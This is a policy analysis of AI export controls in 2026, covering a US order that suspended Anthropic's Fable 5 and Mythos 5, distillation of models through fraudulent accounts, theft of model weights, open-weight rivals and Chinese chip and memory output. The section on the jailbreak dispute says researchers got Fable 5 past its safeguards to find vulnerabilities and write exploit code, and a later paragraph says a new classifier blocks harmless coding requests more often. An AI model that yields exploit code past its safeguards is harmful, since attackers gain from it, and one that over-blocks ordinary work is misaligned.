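Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit line could carry it across a border in about 37 minutes. Running the model is harder than copying it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the file takes at least 35 of them, or 18 if the user compresses each weight to half a byte. Chip controls limit how many copies a country can run,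 but a criminal group can rent 35 chips by the hour.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had already downloaded the files kept them, and programmers soon published modified versions.

A developer also loses control of a model's safeguards once the weights are out. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can quickly add a filter for all users, but it cannot add one to a downloaded copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

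| What a rule restricts | What the recipient gets | Can anyone reverse a release? | American position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending weights | The whole model | No | No control list entry since BIS removed 4E091 in November |
| Remote use | Answers only | Yes, for future answers | No general licence requirement |
| Publishing weights | The whole model, for everyone | No | Outside export law, like published code |

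### The weight control in the diffusion rule

The January 2025 diffusion rule controlled model weights through entry 4E091. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the entry applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed in the previous section, about 32,500 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days.

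BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also applied the control to weights that a foreign company trained abroad on restricted American chips, and to fine-tuned or compressed versions. Firms from the United States and its eighteen close partners could keep controlled weights in most other countries without a licence if the data centre met set security standards. Data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance could not train a model with controlled weights outside the partner countries, or for a customer based outside them. They could adapt an existing one, using up to 25 percent of the computation that had gone into the original.

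BIS did not restrict remote use, and approved operators could sell access to models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts to a model. BIS also wrote that none of its conditions for these operators should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, by the law firm Akin Gump, confirms that the entry did not cover weights that were freely available to the public. BIS meant to raise the compute threshold as stronger open-weight models appeared, because requiring a licence for private weights achieves little when equally good weights are free.

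Because published weights were exempt, a developer that might have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India could have published them worldwide, including in China, without one. The control therefore relied on developers wanting to keep their best models private for commercial reasons.

BIS shelved the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted at the time that BIS had not yet repealed it. The entry for weights was therefore still in the text, unenforced, when the US government first restricted a frontier model a year later.

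### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block the ones that look dangerous.

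On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

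The letter gave a short reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from a copy. Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

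- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in listed countries.

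A bar on foreign nationals became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which shows citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect at once. The company disabled both models for everyone that night. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

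Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether open-weight models already in public use had the same capability and what criteria he would use to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

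Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, letting Anthropic again provide Mythos 5 to listed American organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 organisations, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, and Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, but only for named organisations, which Commerce could vet in a way it could not vet the public.

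Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique that prompted the order in more than 99 percent of cases, but it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

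### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

A government official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision was based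 on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic disputes the seriousness of the finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it wrote that the government had given only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When it later tested other models on the same material, less capable ones, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic added that government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it.

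Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence on the jailbreak, though the company had a large stake in the result. Commerce has published no technical evidence of its own. If the tests are right, the jailbreak gave a Chinese intelligence service nothing it could not already get from a Chinese model.

The more general worry that a filter can be broken is harder to dismiss. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and a state has more time and money to look for one than Amazon's researchers had in three days. A government that thought Mythos-level hacking too dangerous for its rivals had some reason not to rely on a filter. But that worry existed before the release, when officials were already testing the model, and it applies equally to other developers' models with similar abilities. According to Rozenshtein,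 the government reportedly had no plans to put the same control on those models. Earlier in the year it had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It is hard to tell from outside how much that dispute influenced the decision.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Sending weights to a foreign company is plainly an export. It is much less clear that answering a foreigner's question is one, and the June order depended on treating it that way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against the government:

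1. Access by a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" controlled technology or source code to that person.
2. A user of a hosted model sees answers and never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.
3. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.
4. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

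The essay addresses a likely government objection, that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on its answers. But the deemed export rule already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. The essay argues that since export law does not treat this possibility as a release of the source code, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a release either.

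Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some of Fable 5's answers might qualify, such as instructions for building controlled hacking software. A blanket ban would then be a precaution, justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The argument's weakness is that Lutnick named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone make.

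The scope of the order is also hard to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

Critics also cite the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS regulate remote use and would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The House passed it in January by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, since legislatures sometimes confirm powers that an agency already claims. BIS's own behaviour may be better evidence. When it restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres in November 2026, it regulated the export of the chips and did not claim that renting them was an export.

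No court seems likely to settle the question soon. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June (The Next Web (2026)). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could impose this kind of control more clearly by publishing the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, its temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know whether a model was covered. The rule would still need a test that providers can apply. Location and corporate ownership are more practical tests than nationality, and since September 2025 Anthropic has itself barred companies that are more than half owned by firms in China and some other countries. A few weeks' notice and an exemption for the developer's own staff would probably have avoided the worldwide shutdown.

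Kessler told Congress that Commerce had issued the letter without a formal interagency review, because a letter does not need one. He added that developers now know BIS can restrict their models if they bypass the voluntary testing that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though no such letter to the company is public.

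### Copying a model through its answers

A laboratory that cannot get a model's weights can still learn from the model's answers. Distillation usually works like this:

1. The laboratory writes many questions that exercise a skill, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with any reasoning the model shows.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
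4. It trains its own model to produce the answers that remain.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which it does not offer in China. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is about 670 per account on average, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A cap on each account would therefore catch many honest customers and few distillers. The provider has to use shared payment details or similar prompts to detect that thousands of accounts are working together.

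Distillation cannot replace ordinary training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation gives new skills to a model that already has broad knowledge, and this can take surprisingly little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. Two of the fraudulent accounts could have collected that many answers. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model a few months earlier, on sets of competition mathematics problems.

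A government access rule would add little against distillation through fraudulent accounts, because those accounts already broke Anthropic's terms. It could penalise resellers within reach of American courts, and it could let rival providers share information about suspicious accounts without risking liability under competition law. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. American developers have a commercial reason to emphasise distillation, and the Chinese laboratories also publish a good deal of original research.

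### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the developer's filters would have blocked. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and describes five levels of security, the highest of which would resist the most capable states. The best-known leaks so far used simpler methods. LLaMA leaked through a researcher's access, and in January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked one of the French company's models.

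An export rule can require the owner of the weights to protect them, though it does not deter a spy who is already breaking more serious laws. The diffusion rule required data-centre operators approved by BIS to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. Where someone could extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

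This limit is stricter than it sounds. Transferring 2.8 terabytes in six months requires about 180 kilobytes a second, less than a typical video stream, so nearly every useful connection to the model would have needed that review. However, the conditions mostly concerned weights held abroad, and the leading American laboratories keep many of theirs in the United States. When BIS repealed the rule, it removed even this limited requirement.

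### Open-weight rivals

Most people who cannot use a restricted American model can wait for a comparable open-weight model instead of stealing or distilling the restricted one, and the wait is short. Researchers measure this lag as the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to match it.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in general ability by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the latest figures, from 3 December, which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. These figures may understate the lag, because developers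 can train towards public tests. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Hacking ability matters more for a control like the June order, and the lag is longer there. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's own index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

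| Ability | Estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| General, Amazon Ergo | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Hacking | UK AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in what models can do. *Sovereign by necessity* reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July, using 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41 and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the best American models completed 28.5 steps on average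 and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen those results.

Open-weight models are nevertheless good enough to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

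An access control on the best American model therefore delays anyone who can download its successor by roughly three to seven months. That delay is too short to stop a country from acquiring a capability, but it may be long enough for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. The official who told Axios that the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its defences wanted this kind of head start, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected defenders for the same reason. For its first two weeks, the June order worked against this aim because it also took Mythos 5 away from those defenders.

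A government could try to lengthen the lag between open models and the frontier by restricting the publication of weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban on open weights would have removed Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, because only Beijing can stop Moonshot from publishing. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months closer to the frontier than Ergo.

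### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

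China has restricted the export of algorithms before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of export-restricted technologies. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to include the app's algorithm in a sale.

The draft allows remote use, much as the diffusion rule did, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted it. Foreign customers can use a Chinese model while the weights stay on servers in China. This suits a government that wants Chinese companies to sell AI services abroad but keep the underlying technology at home.

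The draft's most important difference from American law is how it treats publication. An American developer may publish weights without permission, but under the draft a Chinese developer may need a licence to publish a restricted model. Even if the process is simple, officials can delay or refuse the licence. Beijing could use that power to keep its strongest models private once they pull ahead, or to withhold them from particular countries during a dispute. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so officials will see what is being exported before they decide how strict to be.

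Foreign users have reason to watch how Beijing uses the licence. After the June shutdown, European lawmakers called American power over access a "kill switch", and *Sovereign by necessity* recommends open-weight models as one protection against it. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If Beijing stopped new releases, copies that users had already downloaded would keep working, but at the current pace they would be a generation old within months. Stopping releases would also make American access controls more effective, because anyone shut out of an American model would have to wait for Ergo's successors instead of Kimi's, which would take about three months longer on Raschka's figures.

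## Estimating what combined tool and chip controls leave a country

Chinese laboratories trail American ones by a few months in model capability, but they are much further behind in compute. The earlier calculation for an invented country can also be applied to China in 2026, though the evidence for some of its terms is much better than for others.

### China's compute in 2026

| Term | Thousands of H100-equivalents | Basis |
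|---|---|---|
| Surviving stock | 1,300–1,600 | Official capacity at the end of 2025, less up to a fifth for failures |
| Legal imports | 70–95 | Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October |
| Smuggled chips | 100–300 | The planning range given earlier |
| Domestic output | 880–1,100 | Huawei alone, then all Chinese designers |
| Compute rented abroad | 80–1,400 | One ByteDance project, then a ceiling from a revenue forecast |
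| Total | about 2,400–4,500 | |

**Existing computing capacity.** The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, puts China's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually are, it equals the capacity of about 1.6 million H100 chips. Some of this equipment is probably idle or unsuited to large models.

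**Legal imports.** Reuters reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which fits a total below 100,000. The table leaves out chips that have not reached the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was withholding import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They would add 13 to 25 percent to China's total.

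That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $15–21 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the two anonymous sources overstated the number. The chips are of little use in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

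Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. It puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at about 80 percent, which implies national production of 1.1 million. Chips finished in December will not be in use until 2027, so the compute available during 2026 is somewhat lower.

**Compute rented abroad** is the least certain term. The Internet Governance Project describes a project in Malaysia where ByteDance was to use about 36,000 B200s, costing more than $2.5 billion. That is about 82,000 H100-equivalents, or 108 times the amount that triggers the American licence requirement of November 2026. At the same price, the $44 billion of Nvidia revenue that Jefferies thinks the new rule puts at risk would buy 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This is an upper limit, because the forecast is for next year and includes customers who are not Chinese.

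China's total is between a tenth and a fifth of what Nvidia alone will produce in 2026, but it is still a great deal of compute. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 32,500 H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output for that year alone could support 27 such runs at once if its software let the chips perform as well as Nvidia's.

### How memory sets Huawei's total

Tool controls and memory controls both act on domestic output. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and memory, so

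chips = the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (usable memory ÷ memory per chip).

Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory, which it considers the scarcer part in 2026. It estimates how many chips each source of memory can supply and adds them up. An Ascend 950 has about half the rated performance of an H100. Given that ratio, the total of 880,000 implies that the older 910C, which has larger dies, has about 0.8 times the rated performance of an H100.

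| Chip | Memory source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Foreign memory accounts for 43 percent of Huawei's compute this year, and most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

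Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. It makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips are on average 6.6 times as powerful. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and it reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips this year, a third more than Epoch AI assumes, so the two estimates reach the same share from different production figures. Both compare rated arithmetic performance, which overstates what Huawei's chips can do with today's software.

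### The control on high-bandwidth memory

The control on HBM is a product control, but it limits how many AI chips a country can make for itself. It can also take effect much sooner than a control on machines, because a chipmaker needs new memory for every chip it makes.

BIS weakened the control by announcing it on 2 December 2024 but not requiring full compliance until 31 December. SemiAnalysis calculates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 13 million that China obtained from all suppliers. A 910C uses eight stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei loses a fifth of its chips in packaging. Seven million stacks would therefore be enough for about 700,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents, so the notice may have given China more than half a year of Huawei's current output.

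Epoch AI works out what remains of the stockpile as follows:

1. The 13 million stacks held 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in all.
2. If Huawei received 80 percent, it had 166 million gigabytes.
3. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including packaging losses.
4. The remaining 45 million is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.
5. Memory smuggled in 2025 took the place of stockpiled memory in about 150,000 chips, which raises the number to 430,000.

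SemiAnalysis describes the control as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E, the generation that made up most of the stockpile, but the threshold in the control list is low enough to cover HBM2E as well. An HBM2E stack delivers about 410 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres. That is 3.7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and the limit is 2.

The rule covers only memory sold on its own, and smugglers appear to have avoided it by shipping memory attached to chips. SemiAnalysis says that the Asian companies CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-working chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that the buyer could remove the memory. Epoch AI treats this as an allegation. It estimated the volume by dividing the companies' above-normal revenue by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and it calls the result highly speculative. SemiAnalysis believes that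 this route closed after it publicised the trade, though other routes may exist.

The 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled memory in 2026 would need only about 10 million gigabytes of it, worth around $140 million. Smuggling ten times as much would cost $1.4 billion and add about 360,000 H100-equivalents, or two-fifths of Huawei's output. An enforcement agency should take that possibility seriously, even though it would barely change the comparison with Nvidia.

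SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign memory. It expected enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. But Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, similar to the kind in phones, which SemiAnalysis had considered unsuitable for leading language models.

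The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4. The slower chip is adequate for processing a user's prompt but poor at generating the answer, which depends on memory speed. The control has reduced the range of work Huawei's chips can do well, as well as the number it can make.

To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a company etches vertical channels through thin memory dies, fills them with copper and stacks the dies. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 in case the United States put it on the Entity List. SemiAnalysis reported that CXMT could still get the most advanced channel-etching machines from Japan. American rules restrict the newest machines for bonding the stacks, but CXMT can use older, slower ones at little extra cost.

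Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Together these two assumptions cut its estimate of what Huawei can make from Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

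### When memory is the bottleneck and when logic is

The American Enterprise Institute, which counted China's scanners to argue for tighter lithography controls, treats logic die production as the decisive bottleneck, while Epoch AI says it is memory. Epoch AI's figures show how both can be right at different dates.

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's compute output with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times, leaving a gap of about 100 times. Memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026 but only about half in 2028.

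The other half comes largely from chip manufacturing. SMIC's best process packs transistors about half as densely as the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5 to 7 nanometres until at least 2030, because China will not have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Nvidia also plans to stack two layers of logic in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip.

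Epoch AI tested its conclusion by supposing that in 2028 Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it, which is far more than ten times today's smuggling. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which at $15 a gigabyte would buy about 13 times the entire stockpile of 2024. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million, still only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

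Huawei would also need the logic dies to go with that memory. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of the Ascend 950's size. At the 38 percent yield calculated earlier, 54 of them work. Two dies give half an H100, so these are the wafers that Huawei would need, before packaging losses:

| Case | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | about 8,000 |
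| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | about 6,000 |
| 2028, with smuggled HBM at ten times the Chinese supply | 11 million | about 67,000 |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 73,000–110,000 |

The first row allows for the 910C's larger dies and lower yield, and is probably too high because Huawei still had some dies from TSMC. The 2030 case is Epoch AI's rough calculation, which assumes 2 million memory wafers a month across China, with 30 percent going to HBM. Denser processes could reduce the later figures by about a sixth.

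According to the Nikkei report cited earlier, China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026 and hopes to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Huawei can therefore get enough logic dies in 2026, although phone processors and other chip designers compete for the same capacity. If China obtained as much extra memory as in the smuggling scenario, it would run out of wafers unless SMIC and its partners expanded their capacity several times over. Memory is likely to be the bottleneck until about 2028, and logic after that if CXMT meets its targets.

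China's negotiators seem to agree that HBM is the main constraint for now. SemiAnalysis reports that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

The two controls therefore need different timetables. Stopping HBM shipments reduces Chinese output within months, while a ban on immersion scanners has to start now to limit output in 2028 and later. Tighter controls on equipment sold to CXMT would keep memory scarce for longer.

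### How many H200s equal Huawei's year

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so 880,000 exported H200s would equal Huawei's output for 2026. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, they would cost $22–31 billion.

Using the H200 rating in TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) can easily produce half that number by mistake, because the rating includes the speed-up on sparse data. It is 3,958 trillion operations a second, twice the figure that Epoch AI uses for the H100.

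Comparing memory bandwidth gives a similar result. Huawei's chips for 2026 have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes a second, assuming 3.2 terabytes a second for each 910C. An H200 has 4.8, so about 800,000 H200s would match them.

The American licensing policy of January 2026 allows exports on this scale. Its initial limit is half the number of H200-class chips ever sold for use in the United States, or about 900,000 according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. IAPS expected the limit to grow by 150,000 a quarter at first, so it may have passed 1.3 million by the autumn. In January IAPS equated 900,000 chips with about two years of Chinese production, using an estimate of 227,400 to 606,400 H100-class chips a year. On Epoch AI's newer figure, 900,000 chips equal about one year of Huawei's production.

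A licence decision can therefore cancel out a year of gains from the equipment and memory controls. This has not happened yet because Beijing has let in few of the chips.

### The case for controlling equipment first

Chip controls work only while the buyer cannot make its own chips, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House, calls chipmaking equipment the foundation of all other technology controls. If China learns to make advanced chips in quantity, a ban on Nvidia's exports will no longer deprive it of much; otherwise, the United States keeps control over chips, data centres and everything built on them.

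Much of the evidence supports him. In 2019 China's best logic process was two generations behind the leaders. By late 2025 it was three behind, and the best process China could run without capacity limits was five behind. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents also show why the chip ban still matters. If Huawei could make ten times as many, Chinese companies would need H200s much less.

The argument is a weaker guide to what to do first. In 2026 a shortage of memory, rather than of equipment for logic chips, limits Huawei's total. A chip ban also takes effect in its first year, whereas the equipment control in the invented example took two years to have any effect. A government worried about the next two years should give priority to chips and memory, while one worried about the 2030s should follow McGuire.

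McGuire's argument also depends on China's reliance on foreign tools, which is falling faster for some tools than for others. He cites a 14 percent share for Chinese suppliers in their home equipment market in 2023, but the estimate for 2025 is 35 percent. His argument is strongest for lithography and measurement tools, where Chinese suppliers are furthest behind. McGuire wants to go much further and ban every tool that handles 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. Most fabs making chips of the 90-nanometre generation or newer also use that size, so the ban would cover much of China's ordinary chip production.

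### The case for selling chips

Nvidia and others draw the opposite conclusion from China's efforts to replace foreign chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, he argues in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The argument has three steps:

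1. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing for CUDA.
2. Huawei then loses the orders that pay for new chips and the users who find faults in its software.
3. China stays dependent, and the United States keeps the power to cut it off later.

ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that changing software is difficult, so developers who have moved to Huawei's CANN may not want to move back. It therefore sees only a limited time to keep China "on the hook".

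There is some evidence for this. Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2024, and Huang said in the spring of 2026 that its share had fallen to zero. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and that it expected $12 billion this year, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April, for Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access. A year earlier, DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Ascend. Huawei has also made the 950 easier to program for people used to CUDA, which weakens ITIF's argument because it relies on switching being hard.

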